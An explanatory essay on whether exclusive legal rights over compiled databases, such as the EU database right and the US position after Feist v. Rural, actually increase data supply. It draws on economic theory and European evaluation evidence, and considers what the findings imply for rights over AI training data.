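# Do exclusive rights over compiled data increase its supply, and what does the answer imply for AI training data?

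## What rights over compiled data are, and what they have to do with AI training

A compilation is a collection of facts, works or other items that someone has gathered and arranged, whether or not that person created any of them. Telephone directories, law reports, price lists, anthologies and scientific databases are all compilations, and so are most of the collections of text and images on which companies train AI models. A collection that took years to gather may take only minutes to copy. Some legal systems therefore give the compiler an exclusive right, which is a legal power to forbid others to copy or use the collection, and so to set the terms of a licence. Supporters of such rights argue that without them fewer people would pay to build compilations. The European Union accepted that argument in 1996 and created a special right for database makers. Five years earlier, the US Supreme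 Court had refused to let copyright protect the effort of gathering a compilation.

The disagreement produced a good deal of evidence on whether such rights increase the supply of data. That evidence matters again now that authors, publishers and websites are asking for control over the material AI developers train on, or payment for its use.

### A telephone directory and four ways to protect it

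A telephone directory is a simple example of the problem. An outsider compiling one from scratch would have to go door to door or phone a whole town, but anyone with a printed copy can reproduce it cheaply. An alphabetical list of names and numbers is not creative, so ordinary copyright, which covers original expression, is poorly suited to protecting it.

In most countries, the compiler might still claim copyright in the selection or arrangement of the entries if those choices show some originality. A critic who picks a city's fifty best restaurants can stop a rival from publishing the same fifty as a list, but cannot stop anyone from using the restaurants' addresses.

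The more generous "sweat of the brow" doctrine grants copyright in a compilation for labour or expense, even without creativity. In a 1922 American case, a court reasoned that a man who walks the streets noting down each inhabitant's name and occupation becomes the author of what he collects. A later compiler then has to collect the same information himself. Britain long followed this approach, and Australian law appeared to as well, according to Mondaq's *Can a database be protected by copyright*, which cites another dispute over telephone directories.

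The European database right is separate from copyright and rewards investment directly. Its terms come below.

Finally, a compiler can rely on contracts and technical locks instead of a special right. A publisher can put a database behind a login, encrypt it, and make each subscriber promise not to copy it. Band and Butler's *Overlapping Forms of Protection for Databases* describes American publishers who have done this successfully, and others who have sued under older doctrines. eBay, for example, won a case by arguing that a company trespassed on its computers when the company's software queried eBay's listings up to 100,000 times a day. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while an exclusive right binds everyone.

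### Feist v. Rural

The leading American case is the US Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, the only telephone provider in its part of northwest Kansas, claimed protection for its white pages, which held about 7,700 listings. Feist published directories for wider areas, and the one in dispute covered 11 telephone service areas and held 46,878 listings. Feist offered to pay all 11 telephone companies for their data. Only Rural refused, and Feist used its listings anyway. Feist's staff investigated 4,935 of them and usually added a street address, but 1,309 entries in the finished directory still matched Rural's exactly. Four of those were fictitious listings that Rural had planted to detect copying.

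The lower courts sided with Rural. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that copyright requires originality, which means the maker must have created the work independently and with at least a little creativity. The Court treated this as a constitutional requirement, because the Constitution empowers Congress to protect the "Writings" of "Authors". Facts have no author, since people discover them rather than create them. A selection or arrangement of facts can be original, but Rural had listed the most basic details of every subscriber in alphabetical order, and the Court saw no creativity in that. Even an original compilation gets only "thin" copyright. Rivals may take the facts, provided they do not reproduce the same selection and arrangement.

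The Court conceded that this might look unfair to the compiler, but reasoned that copyright exists to promote the progress of knowledge, not to reward labour, and that making each new compiler start from scratch wastes effort. The ruling settles what American copyright can cover. Whether people compile less without sweat-of-the-brow protection is an empirical question, and *Feist* is an odd case to use as evidence either way, because Rural needed no extra incentive to compile its directory. Customers gave Rural their names and addresses when they applied for a line, Rural assigned the numbers, and a state regulation required it to publish a directory every year. A lower court later found that Rural had refused the licence to extend its telephone monopoly into yellow pages advertising.

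American compilers still have some protection after *Feist*. Band and Butler point out that most commercially valuable databases have many more fields than a telephone directory, and that courts have often found enough creativity in the choice of fields to support a copyright claim. Any comparison between Europe and the United States is therefore between stronger and weaker protection.

### The European database right

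Before 1996 the law varied within Europe too. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), Britain protected the labour behind a database, continental countries generally protected only databases that were intellectual creations, and some Nordic countries had a special rule for catalogues. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) replaced these rules with two layers of protection.

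The copyright layer resembles *Feist*. It protects databases whose selection or arrangement is the author's own intellectual creation, regardless of the effort involved. In *Football Dataco and Others v Yahoo! UK Ltd and Others* (2012), the European Court of Justice applied that rule to football fixture lists and held that significant labour and skill do not in themselves justify copyright.

The other layer is the database right, which lawyers call the *sui generis* right (Latin for "of its own kind"). In the preamble to the Database Directive, the European Union justified the right by arguing that databases take considerable money and labour to make, while others can copy them at a fraction of the cost. It also predicted that investment in modern information systems would not take place in Europe without stable and uniform protection. Researchers can check that prediction against what happened,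 and the European Commission's own evaluations found no proven effect on database production.

A database is a collection of independent items, arranged systematically or methodically, that users can access individually. To qualify for the right, its maker must show a substantial investment, in quantity or quality, in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The maker is whoever takes the initiative and the financial risk, which excludes subcontractors.

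The maker can then prevent others from extracting or re-utilising all or a substantial part of the contents. Extraction means transferring the contents to another medium, even temporarily, and re-utilisation means making them available to the public. Lawful users of a published database may take insubstantial parts for any purpose, and a contract cannot remove that freedom. But they may not take such parts repeatedly and systematically in a way that conflicts with the database's normal exploitation or unreasonably harms the maker.

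Protection lasts 15 years from the 1 January after the maker completes the database, or after publication if the database is published within that period. A substantial new investment in the contents starts a new term, and a substantial check of the existing entries can count as such an investment. Hugenholtz (2005) concludes in *Abuse of Database Right* that a regularly updated database is permanently protected.

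The database right is available only to nationals and residents of EU countries and to companies with a genuine base there. The EU can extend it by agreement to makers elsewhere, but only if their countries offer comparable protection. The United States does not, so an American publisher can hold copyright in Europe for a creative arrangement of data but have no database right in the contents.

In 2019 the European Union added text-and-data-mining exceptions that bear on AI, allowing people to copy protected material for computer analysis without permission. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may do this for scientific research wherever they have lawful access. Commercial developers may do it unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the use. Band and Butler doubt that the commercial exception will achieve much, because reserving the use is so easy.

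In 2021 the Court of Justice narrowed what counts as infringement in *‘CV-Online Latvia’ SIA v. ‘Melons’ SIA*, a case about a search engine that indexed another company's job advertisements. The Court held that a database's maker can object only if the copying threatens the maker's chance of recovering its investment through the database's normal operation. A developer that copies a whole database to train a model would seem to be extracting it, but under this test the maker would also have to show a threat to that recovery.

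### Creating data and obtaining it

The most important limit on the right dates from November 2004, when the European Court of Justice decided four cases about sport and gambling on the same day. Its *Press Release Nº 89/04* (2004) summarises them. In three, betting operators in Finland, Sweden and Greece were using English and Scottish football fixture lists without a licence from Fixtures Marketing, the company that licensed the lists abroad. In the fourth, the British Horseracing Board objected to the bookmaker William Hill showing details of races and runners online, which it took from newspapers and from a subscription service that used the Board's database.

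In *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004), the European Court of Justice held that the money a league spends deciding who will play whom and when does not count as investment in "obtaining" the contents of a fixture list. Obtaining means seeking out items that already exist and collecting them. The court reasoned that the purpose of the right is to promote systems for storing and processing existing information, not the creation of material that somebody might later collect. A business that creates its own data can still qualify, but it must show a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting the data that is separate from the cost of creating it. The leagues could not show this, because they already knew the fixtures from having set them.

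The Horseracing Board lost for a related reason, although its database took about £4 million a year and some 80 employees to maintain, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Nobody disputed that the database as a whole was protected. But the Court held that choosing a race's date and runners, and checking each horse before entering it, were part of creating the data. William Hill had therefore taken no substantial part of what the right protects.

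Fixture lists are by-product databases, which a business generates anyway in its main activity. Hugenholtz defends excluding them from protection, arguing that if the right is meant to encourage investment, there is no reason to grant it for data that would exist regardless. He counts telephone listings among the by-products, so Rural would probably have struggled to get protection in Europe as well, though some national courts had protected telephone directories before 2004.

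The line between creating data and obtaining it is sometimes hard to draw. Derclaye and Husovec, in *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0*, give the example of flight connections. An airline that creates the data by scheduling its own flights gets no protection, while a company that buys the identical data might, because the purchase could count as investment in obtaining it. An outsider comparing the two databases cannot tell which one is safe to copy. Scientific measurements are even harder to classify. Band and Butler read the rulings as excluding the results of experiments unless the maker puts in substantial extra effort, but Hugenholtz is unsure that the Court would go so far.

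### The three steps of data supply

The Court's distinction is useful outside the law, because data supply covers how much data people create, how much they compile and how much they release to others. A weather service creates data when it records a temperature. It, or somebody else, compiles data by gathering years of readings, correcting them and putting them in a usable order. The holder releases the compilation by publishing, selling or licensing it. One organisation may do all three, but it decides on each separately, so a right may affect one of those decisions without affecting the others.

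A football league, for instance, draws up fixtures in order to play football. A right over the list would bring in licence fees but would not lead the league to create more fixtures. The European right targets compilation, which it could increase or reduce. It may protect the revenue of whoever compiles first, but it also raises costs for anyone who builds on earlier compilations. If Rural had won, Feist would have had to canvass Rural's customers itself or leave them out of its directory.

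The effect of a right on the release of data is just as uncertain. A company that fears copying may keep its data to itself, and a right could make it confident enough to publish. But the same right lets a company refuse to license its data, as Rural did. Many holders can refuse in practice even without such a right. Hugenholtz notes that a business that is the only source of some data can control it through contracts and access locks. He adds that a would-be competitor then needs the holder to be obliged to supply the data on fair terms.

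So a rise in the number of databases on sale could mean that people created new data, organised existing data, or merely started selling compilations they had previously kept in-house.

### Rights in a collection and rights in its items

A right in a collection is also different from copyright in each thing inside it. Band and Butler give the example of a collection of poems. Each poet may hold copyright in a poem, while the editor holds a separate copyright in the selection and arrangement. If the editor invested enough in gathering the poems, a European database right may also apply. Anyone who wants to copy the whole anthology may need permission from the editor and every poet.

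A compiler's right over a database and the copyright in its contents do not expand each other. An editor cannot include a poem without the poet's consent. If the poet grants only a non-exclusive licence, the editor normally cannot stop the poet from licensing the same poem to someone else, as long as that person does not take it from the editor's database. No one holds copyright in a fact such as a temperature reading, so any control over it must come from the compiler's rights, a contract or technical restrictions on access.

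AI training data includes both kinds of material, among many others. The table groups the data by whose right is at stake and by how closely the evidence on database rights applies.

| Kind of training data | Who might hold a right, and in what | Bearing of the database evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped works, such as articles, books and photographs | Authors and publishers, in each work | By analogy |
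| Curated datasets, which a compiler selects, cleans and organises from existing material | The compiler, in the collection; authors, in any works inside it | Direct for the compiler's work |
| User contributions, such as forum answers and reviews | Contributors, in what they write; the platform, in the collection | Direct for the platform, by analogy for contributors |
| Factual databases, such as prices or measurements | The compiler, in the collection | Direct, except for many by-products |
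| Commissioned data, which a developer pays people to make | Whoever the contract names; perhaps the developer, in the collection | Mostly by analogy |

European lawmakers designed the database right for products such as factual databases and curated datasets. If it failed to increase their production, that is evidence that a similar right for people who compile training sets today would fail too. The inference is weaker for novelists, because they create their work, while database makers mostly collect existing material. Novels also already have copyright, so the dispute is over whether that copyright should extend to training.

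With user contributions, users write the material and a platform compiles it. In the Latvian case, employers wrote the job advertisements and CV-Online ran the database, and the Court considered whether CV-Online could recover its investment. Evidence about rights that protect this kind of investment may help predict whether a platform will keep organising and publishing its users' posts, but it does not show whether users will keep writing them.

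A developer that commissions data, for example by hiring doctors to write answers to medical questions, pays for the work before there is anything to copy, so the doctors can earn their fee without an exclusive right. The developer may still want to keep the results from rivals, but it can often do so by keeping them secret. Under the 2004 rulings, its spending on the writing would probably count as spending on creating data, which the database right was never meant to encourage.

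## What economic theory predicts

The European Union defended its database right on the grounds that a database costs more to make than to copy. Economists make the same point about information in general, and it leads to the prediction that an exclusive right will increase supply. Under other economic arguments, the right may have no effect, or may produce more databases of one kind and fewer of another.

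### The case for a right

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is costly to exclude people who have not paid. *A New Outlook on the Economic Dimension of the Database Protection Debate* (Bitton, 2005) explains that compilations largely fit this description because any number of people can use the same facts, and cheap copying makes it hard to exclude those who do not pay.

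Suppose a company can compile a trade directory for $100,000 and print each copy for $1. Ten thousand firms would each pay up to $15 for a copy, or $150,000 in total. Compiling the directory and printing their copies would cost $110,000, so it is worth making. The compiler has to charge at least $11 a copy to break even. But once the directory is on sale, a rival can copy it without paying to gather the entries, and can sell it at a profit for $2. The compiler has to match that price or lose its customers. As more copiers enter, the price falls towards $1, and the compiler never recovers its $100,000. A company that foresees this will not compile the directory. It does better to wait for another company to take the risk, and if every company waits, no directory is made. An exclusive right would let the compiler stop the copiers, charge $15 and earn $40,000.

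Databases may be especially vulnerable to this problem. Bitton cites the legal scholar Jerome Reichman, who observed that a database's know-how is visible in the product itself. A rival therefore has the data as soon as it buys a copy. Working out how to manufacture a machine, by comparison, may take a rival months, and the inventor has the market to itself in the meantime.

In 1997 the economist Laura D'Andrea Tyson and Edward Sherry argued before a committee of the US Congress that a statute protecting databases would lead to more of them being created and made available. According to Bitton, they were paid consultants to the Information Industry Association, whose members stood to gain from such a law. This is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though it does not make the argument wrong.

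Some critics of the European database right accepted much of the argument for it. In *Intellectual Property Rights in Data?*, Reichman and Samuelson (1997) agreed that existing law often gave producers of information too little time to recover their investment, which kept production too low. They still opposed the European right and a similar bill in the US Congress because they thought both gave database makers a far stronger monopoly than the problem required. Protection would last almost indefinitely and be subject to few exceptions. They expected it to harm scientific research and shut out companies that improve on existing data.

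Reichman and Samuelson proposed two alternatives to an exclusive right. One was a law against unfair competition, which would target the conduct of copiers who undercut a compiler. Under the other, which they preferred, a second company could use the compiler's data without permission but would have to contribute to the cost of gathering it. Lawyers call this a liability rule. Both were meant to give the compiler enough of a head start to recover its investment. The head of the US Copyright Office also told Congress that investors in databases needed a new law, and that she preferred one against misappropriation to an exclusive property right (*Statement of Marybeth Peters*, 1999). To justify an exclusive right, its supporters would therefore have to show both that the market produces too few databases and that a milder remedy would fail.

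Yen (1991), in *The Legacy of Feist*, argued that copyright in factual compilations makes sense where market conditions prevent compilers from recovering their costs, but not where compilers recover those costs easily or a government or non-profit organisation pays them.

### Why compilers may not need one

Maurer (1999), in *Raw Knowledge*, a study for the US National Research Council, asked why companies in the United States kept investing in databases even though the country had never passed a database statute. The commercial Gale Directory of Databases listed 9,385 electronic databases in January 1995. Maurer drew a random sample of 100 from its CD-ROM listings to see how their publishers managed without a statute.

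Publishers regularly updated 73 of the 100 discs, so a copier would always be selling an old edition. Forty-six, including some of those 73, consisted of text, images or multimedia, mostly electronic versions of books, journals and newspapers that copyright already protected. Some publishers had combined public data with their own search software, which a copier could not legally reproduce. Fifteen of the discs were commercial editions of public-domain data without such improvements. Anyone could have copied those, but Maurer suggests that large publishers were better at finding the few scattered customers who wanted them.

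Maurer also examined 100 websites that offered databases. On 21 of them, a commercial provider let visitors search the database but not download the underlying data, which weakens Reichman's point that a database reveals everything to its buyer. Another 16 commercial sites charged nothing. Some such sites earn money from listings, such as job advertisements paid for by employers, and others use free data to attract customers for another product. Maurer suggests that these companies may welcome copying because it spreads their listings.

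A survey of companies outside the database industry also suggests that being first can be enough protection. Gilbert (1999), in *Economic Factors in the Production, Dissemination, and Use of Scientific and Technical Databases*, reports that Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked about 1,000 managers of American research units what had protected their innovations from competitors. The managers credited lead time for 52.4% of their new products and secrecy for 51.2%. Patents ranked sixth of eight methods and did not rank first in any of the 35 industries. Gilbert took this as a warning against strong rights in databases. But the comparison is imperfect because a manufacturing process is usually harder to copy than a list.

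In 1999 Maurer and Suzanne Scotchmer argued in the journal *Science* that Congress should pass no database law for the time being, because the costs would exceed the benefits. Maurer's samples support the view that many compilers can manage without a right. But a sample of existing databases can't be used to count the ones companies decided not to make. The publisher Elsevier told Maurer that its non-scientific divisions had sometimes rejected database projects because they worried about protection, although its science division never had.

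Self-protection can also distort what compilers produce. Maurer describes a group at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory that maintained the Table of Isotopes, a large database of nuclear science. The group gave the data away online, and a publisher sold it as a book and CD-ROM. To keep ahead of copiers, the publisher required new material every year, along with special graphics and software. Without these demands, the group would probably have put more work into the underlying data, which lagged the scientific literature by an average of five years. An exclusive right might therefore improve a database like this one without increasing the number of databases.

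A right over by-product databases, which their makers produce anyway, can even prevent others from making something new. Gilbert describes the Magill case, in which television stations in Ireland and Northern Ireland published their own daily programme listings and a company called Magill wanted to combine them into a weekly guide. The stations used their copyright in the listings to stop it. Since they would have drawn up the schedules anyway, the copyright blocked a new compilation without leading to the creation of any more data. The European Court of Justice held that the stations had abused a dominant position by refusing to license the listings.

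### Higher costs for later compilers

Magill faced an extreme form of a common difficulty. Bitton argues that the usual case for a right ignores the fact that people make databases partly by drawing on other databases. If the earlier ones are protected, a new compiler has to buy licences or gather the data again. Novelists and software writers also borrow from earlier work, but Bitton believes database makers depend on it more heavily.

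Maurer found that nearly all scientific databases had grown by combining and extending earlier ones. The Table of Isotopes, for example, drew on about half a dozen. The Berkeley group that compiled it added to them by comparing experiments, checking calculations and working out values that the original researchers had not reported. If exclusive rights had covered those earlier databases, each owner could have charged the group a fee or refused permission to use the data.

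The same company may both sell and buy data, which helps to explain why the industry did not unite behind a new right. Bitton suggests that companies supported or opposed legislation according to how much data they produced and how much they borrowed. In Europe, database producers wanted strong protection, while information brokers in the same trade association saw it as a threat to their business. American internet companies warned Congress that search engines would cost more to run if they had to license collections of web pages from competitors.

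How much an exclusive right raises a compiler's costs depends on whether the compiler can get the data elsewhere. The European right covers copying from a particular database and leaves others free to gather the same facts from their original sources. When two databases compete, as Lexis and Westlaw do in legal research, neither can charge much more than the other. But some data has only one source. A newcomer cannot measure last century's temperatures, so whoever holds the readings can set the price.

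Even moderate prices can add up when a project needs many licences. When too many people hold rights over the ingredients of a product, the cost of dealing with them all reduces its value for everyone, which Gilbert calls an "anti-commons" problem. He suggests several limits on any new right, including leaving old and unimproved databases in the public domain and allowing people to copy data into new non-commercial databases.

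### Paying people to be first

An exclusive right can also encourage spending that adds little to the supply of data. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that people can spend too much on acquiring information as well as too little. A trader who learns a day early that a harvest has failed can make a large profit by buying grain. Most of that profit comes from the people who sold the grain too cheaply, and the discovery does not produce any more grain. The private reward for knowing first can therefore exceed the benefit to society.

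The same reasoning suggests that a valuable right over databases could start a race to compile them. If three companies each spend $50,000 compiling the same data and only the first to finish can sell it, society spends $150,000 on a database that one company could have produced for $50,000. Investment would be high, but users would have no more data than if one company had done the work alone.

The European right gives the first company less protection than this, because a slower company may still sell data that it gathered independently. The risk is greater where customers need only one source, or where the first company can prevent others from gathering the data at all. But a right that permits independent collection can also cause duplication, because later compilers must repeat work that they could otherwise have copied. The Supreme Court objected to this waste in *Feist*. In both cases,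 how much companies spend on databases is a poor guide to how much data people can use.

### Keeping people out of data that many could use

Gilbert notes that the efficient price for using something is the cost of one more use, which for data is close to zero. Any higher price excludes people who would have benefited at almost no cost to anyone else. In the trade directory example, suppose another 5,000 firms would each pay $5. A copy costs only $1 to print, but the compiler makes more money by selling 10,000 copies at $15 than by selling 15,000 at $5. The 5,000 firms therefore go without, which loses $4 of value per firm, or $20,000 in total. That loss is acceptable if the directory would not otherwise exist, but it achieves nothing if the compiler would have made the directory anyway.

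After the US government privatised its Landsat satellites, the price of an image rose from about $400 to $4,400, according to Bitton, which was more than most academic researchers could afford. Gilbert blames the decision to put a single company in charge of the source, while Tyson and Sherry blame the terms of the contract. The price rise is therefore stronger evidence about monopoly over a source than about database rights, though such a right could create a similar monopoly where no substitute exists.

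The most developed model of the problem comes from Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. They imagine an economy of firms that each make a different product using labour and data. Self-driving cars are one of their examples: each mile that customers drive generates data that could improve every manufacturer's cars. A firm's output is

output = D^η × L

where L is its labour, D is the data it uses, and η (eta) measures how much data matters. D is a weighted sum of the firm's own data and a bundle of data from other firms. Every firm can use the same bundle at once, so wider sharing makes all of them more productive. But a firm that sells its data also helps its competitors and becomes more likely to lose its place in the market. Consumers, for their part, lose some privacy when firms use or share data about them.

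Jones and Tonetti then compare different owners and mainly find that firms share too little, while consumers who own the data about themselves come close to the best outcome. In a numerical example from the 2019 working-paper version, the ideal, after allowing for privacy, is for other firms to have access to 56% of the data. When firms own the data, they sell only 13% of it, and welfare, measured in terms of consumption, is 93% of the ideal. When consumers own it, they sell 49%, and welfare exceeds 99% of the ideal. A ban on selling data reduces welfare to 40% of the ideal.

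The percentages illustrate the model and are not estimates for a real economy. Firm ownership can even perform slightly better if competition poses little threat to firms and consumers care a lot about privacy. The result also depends on consumers being unable to promise their data to a single firm. If they could, a firm would pay them for exclusive access, and its competitors would again lack the data.

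Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that data arises automatically whenever people consume something, so it cannot show whether a right would persuade anyone to invest in creating or compiling data. It also does not compare ownership with free copying. In the model, a right's effect on the release of data depends on who holds the right and whether that holder benefits from selling widely. The European right goes to the investor, which will often be a company with competitors. Such a company might hoard its data even without the right, so the right would not be the cause, but the model gives little reason to expect that ownership alone would end the hoarding.

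### A worked example

An example shows how the arguments for and against a right can both be correct. Suppose three companies are each deciding whether to compile a database. Each goes ahead if its earnings from the database, minus any licence fees, exceed the cost of compiling it. Database A requires collecting original data. Database B combines four older databases, which exist with or without the right and are not counted. Database C is a by-product of its owner's main business.

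| | Database A | Database B | Database C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compiling | 100 | 60 | Paid anyway |
| Earnings without a right | 80 | 110 | Irrelevant to the decision |
| Profit without a right | −20 | 50 | Made anyway |
| Earnings with a right | 130 | 115 | Irrelevant to the decision |
| Licence fees with a right | 0 | 4 × 15 = 60 | 0 |
| Profit with a right | 30 | −5 | Made anyway |

Companies make databases B and C without an exclusive right, and A and C with one. The right adds A and eliminates B, but the total is two either way, so someone who only counted databases might conclude that the right had no effect.

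Giving up B to get A is not necessarily an improvement. Each database earns more than it costs under the rule that allows it to exist, A by 30 and B by 50. Earnings only roughly measure what a database is worth to its users, but on these figures society gives up the better project.

A slightly lower licence fee would change the outcome. B can afford up to 13.75 for each licence. At 13 it would make a profit of 3, and the right would raise the total to three databases. All four owners would be better off accepting 13 than losing the sale, but each has an incentive to hold out for 15 and hope that the others settle for less. A right to payment at a fixed rate of 13 would prevent them from holding out. It would also let competitors use A's data for a fee, so A might earn less than 130. Its maker would still build A if they expected to earn more than 100.

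### What the evidence would have to show

If copying is the main obstacle to producing databases, a country should produce more of them after introducing an exclusive right than a similar country without one, and fewer after withdrawing protection. The difference should be largest for databases that are expensive to compile and rarely updated, since being first to market protects their makers least. The difference should be small where governments pay for the work.

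If the cost of inputs matters more, databases that combine existing sources should become rarer or more expensive after a right takes effect, even if people collect more original data. New companies should also find it harder to enter markets that depend on data from a single source. The worked example shows that the total supply of databases could rise, fall or stay the same, so researchers have to distinguish between kinds of database and count those that disappear as well as those that appear.

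If lead time, updating and service usually give companies enough reason to compile data, an exclusive right should make little difference to the number of databases of any kind. It might still change how companies run their databases, for example by letting them spend less on software and passwords and more on the data. When data is a by-product of other work, a right should increase licence revenue without leading anyone to create more data. If companies are racing for a prize, investment should grow faster than the amount of distinct data available to users.

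Jones and Tonetti's model predicts that companies will be reluctant to sell data to their competitors even when the law protects it. It also predicts that data will circulate more widely when it belongs to people who have nothing to fear from competition.

*An evidence free zone* places the burden of proof on whoever wants a new monopoly. The essay also describes the test that would settle the matter, in which one country adopts a new right, a similar country does not, and researchers compare the two after several years. Something close to this test occurred when Europe adopted the database right in 1996 and America decided not to follow.

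## What happened in Europe after the 1996 database right

The European Union gave its 15 members until 1 January 1998 to write the database right into national law, and the slowest took until 2001. The three main studies comparing database production before and after the right took effect are Maurer's, published in 2001, and the European Commission's official evaluations of 2005 and 2018. All three found some growth after 1998, but none could show that the right had caused a lasting increase.

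### A rush of new companies

Maurer's 2001 study, *Across Two Worlds*, followed 1,164 database providers in five countries from 1993 to 2001. He found that unusually many companies entered the European market just after the right took effect, but that the rate of entry soon fell to roughly its earlier level. In some countries, many companies also left the market. Maurer, Hugenholtz and Harlan Onsrud described the same one-time rise in *Science*.

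In *An evidence free zone*, the legal scholar Jamie Boyle gives national figures for the three years after the right took effect. Britain's database industry, the strongest in Europe, added about 200 databases. Germany's added nearly 300, but about 200 of those soon disappeared. In France the number of databases hardly changed, and the number of providers fell sharply. American companies added about 900 without any such right.

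Boyle concludes that Europe got a temporary boost in exchange for a permanent loss of competition. But the brief rise in entry that Maurer found doesn't by itself mean that the right failed. Suppose a country has 1,000 databases and a new right makes another 100 worth compiling. Companies will build those 100 over the first few years, and the industry will then grow at its old rate from a higher level.

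The survival of the extra databases is a better sign of success, and about two thirds of the German ones did not last. Britain did better, but British copyright had already protected the labour of compiling, so the new right changed less there than in France or Germany. If weak protection had been holding compilers back, France and Germany should have gained more than Britain. Instead, Britain gained about 200 databases, Germany about 100 after the losses, and France almost none. This pattern is the reverse of what supporters of the right would expect, though these are rough totals for only three countries, and compilers in some of them could already use unfair competition law against copiers.

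The 900 American databases are harder to interpret because the American industry was much larger to begin with. It could add more databases than Britain, France and Germany combined without growing at a faster rate.

### Counting entries in the Gale Directory

The European Commission based its evaluations on the Gale Directory of Databases, the commercial listing from which Maurer had drawn his sample of CD-ROMs. Its *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005) reports 3,092 entries from the European Union in 1998 and 4,085 in 2001. By 2004 the number had fallen back to 3,095.

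For its second evaluation, the Commission hired consultants and legal scholars, Fisher, Chicot and colleagues (2018), whose *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC* extended the Gale series with editions covering 2008 to 2013. They and the Commission asked the industry for better statistics, but nobody could supply any. The table combines the figures from both evaluations. The last column, calculated from the others or from the 2013 totals, shows how many American databases the directory listed for each European one.

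| Year | European entries | European share of entries | US share of entries | US entries per European entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,092 | – | – | – |
| 2001 | 4,085 | – | – | – |
| 2002 | – | 33% | 62% | 1.9 |
| 2004 | 3,095 | 24% | 72% | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 4,684 | – | – | 3.1 (14,604 US entries) |

In 2005 the European Commission saw the decline in Europe's share as a sign that the database right might have had the opposite of its intended effect. In 2018 it more cautiously concluded that the right had neither closed nor widened the gap with the United States, noting that the balance between the two had been fairly stable since 2004.

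It would also be misleading to credit every change in the series to the law. European entries rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, just after the European Court of Justice had narrowed the right. The Commission links this rise to digitisation, as publishers put traditional databases online, though a simple before-and-after comparison would credit it to weaker protection. If digitisation can explain the growth after 2004, it could also explain some of the growth between 1998 and 2001, which a supporter of the right might credit to the law.

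European entries fell again in 2012 and 2013. American entries and the worldwide total also fell between 2010 and 2013. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the fall partly reflects how much effort Gale put into collecting entries for the directory, so the count may have changed even if no databases opened or closed.

Both evaluations found that the right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases. In 2018 the Commission advised caution about this conclusion because there was so little evidence. Fisher and colleagues go further in one chapter and infer that no positive quantitative effect can be attributed to the right. In their conclusion they call the evidence scarce and inconclusive, which describes these figures better.

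### What database makers said

In August and September 2005 the Commission also sent an online survey to 500 publishers, data suppliers, distributors and other organisations in the database business, and 101 replied. According to *Should Europe repeal its database law*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, 75% of respondents knew that the right existed, and 80% of those felt protected or well protected by it. Most respondents also believed that the right had brought legal certainty, made databases cheaper to protect and created business opportunities. Publishers argued that it was crucial to their continued success.

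The Commission sent this survey to the industry that held the right, and four fifths of the organisations it contacted didn't reply. Companies that cared about the right were probably the most likely to answer. Even so, about a quarter of the respondents were apparently unaware of the right more than seven years after the deadline for adopting it, so it can hardly have influenced what they chose to compile.

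In 2017 the Commission held a public consultation, including users and academics. It received 113 replies, 83 from organisations and 30 from individuals. Sixty-seven respondents owned databases. Among those who named their sector, publishers were the largest group, with 17 replies. Six transport associations sent identical answers.

Of the owners who answered, 50.8% thought that the right had encouraged investment in advanced information processing or stimulated database production. Only 67 owners took part, and they could skip questions, so this is at most 34 owners. Among all respondents, 41.3% agreed that the right had encouraged such investment and 45.2% disagreed. Every publisher who answered thought that the right had stimulated production.

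Fisher and colleagues ran a separate online survey of database makers that autumn. Most said the Directive had not influenced their decisions to invest in collecting or generating data, setting up a database or checking its contents. More than half also thought the right had not increased investment in databases in the European Union, or the number of databases produced there.

The Commission counts 171 responses to this survey, 105 from makers and users and 66 from experts. The consultants count 237 (145 and 92, respectively), but their total includes partial responses, according to an annex to the *Study in support of the evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC*. Some findings rest on far fewer people. For example, 17 respondents reported high or moderate reliance on the database right, compared with 18 for contracts and 24 for technical locks. The consultants warn that the sample does not represent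 the whole industry.

The answers to the consultation and the survey can both be sincere, since a publisher may believe that the right encourages investment in general even though it never changed the publisher's own plans. But publishers' answers about their own decisions deserve more weight. They know more about their own budgets than about the industry's, and because the right benefits them, they had little to gain by denying that it influenced them.

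However, the survey is weak evidence about commercial compilers, because only about a quarter of the makers sold or licensed their databases for a fee. Most gave them away or kept them for internal use. A library that publishes a free catalogue has no sales to lose to a copier, so its answer reveals little about companies that do. In the survey, 65% reported high reliance on the right for databases that they sold or licensed, compared with 26% for databases that they made freely available. The right may therefore have mattered to a commercial minority, although makers who relied on it to protect a database might have created that database anyway.

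In November 2017 the consultants held a workshop in Brussels with representatives of 25 organisations. Commercial publishers there said that they would not invest in databases without adequate legal protection. Some owners said that without the right they would have invested less in certain databases, such as collections of old literature. The right could have led to the creation or improvement of these databases, but the participants gave no figures to support their claims. The publishers also do business outside Europe without the right, although they described it as more complicated.

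### A right for disputes

The surveys suggest that owners value the right mainly because it helps them stop others from copying their databases. The Commission found that owners mostly use it once a dispute has begun, and seldom when they plan or license a database. Experts told the consultants that people generally ignore the right when they draw up contracts.

Database owners usually deal with customers through contracts. In the 2017 consultation, 52.5% of owners, and 78.6% of those in publishing, said they always used contract terms to control copying. Owners at the workshop said the database right was most useful against people who had no contract with them, such as those who scrape websites.

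A right that people use only in disputes could still encourage investment. A company might compile an expensive database because it knows that a court would stop a copier. But this works only if the company considers the protection when it decides to invest, and most of the database makers in the survey said that the Directive had not influenced that decision.

One reason may be that nobody can be sure which databases qualify. The law requires a "substantial" investment but doesn't set an amount. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted an investment of €4,000. In 2013 France's highest civil court refused protection for two databases on which the maker had spent about €180,000 and €388,000 over 20 years. In the Commission's consultation, 62.4% of respondents found the requirement unclear and difficult to apply. A company cannot rely much on protection it may not have. The right may also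 be a weaker deterrent because potential copiers don't know about it. Fisher and colleagues found that many users were unfamiliar with the Directive.

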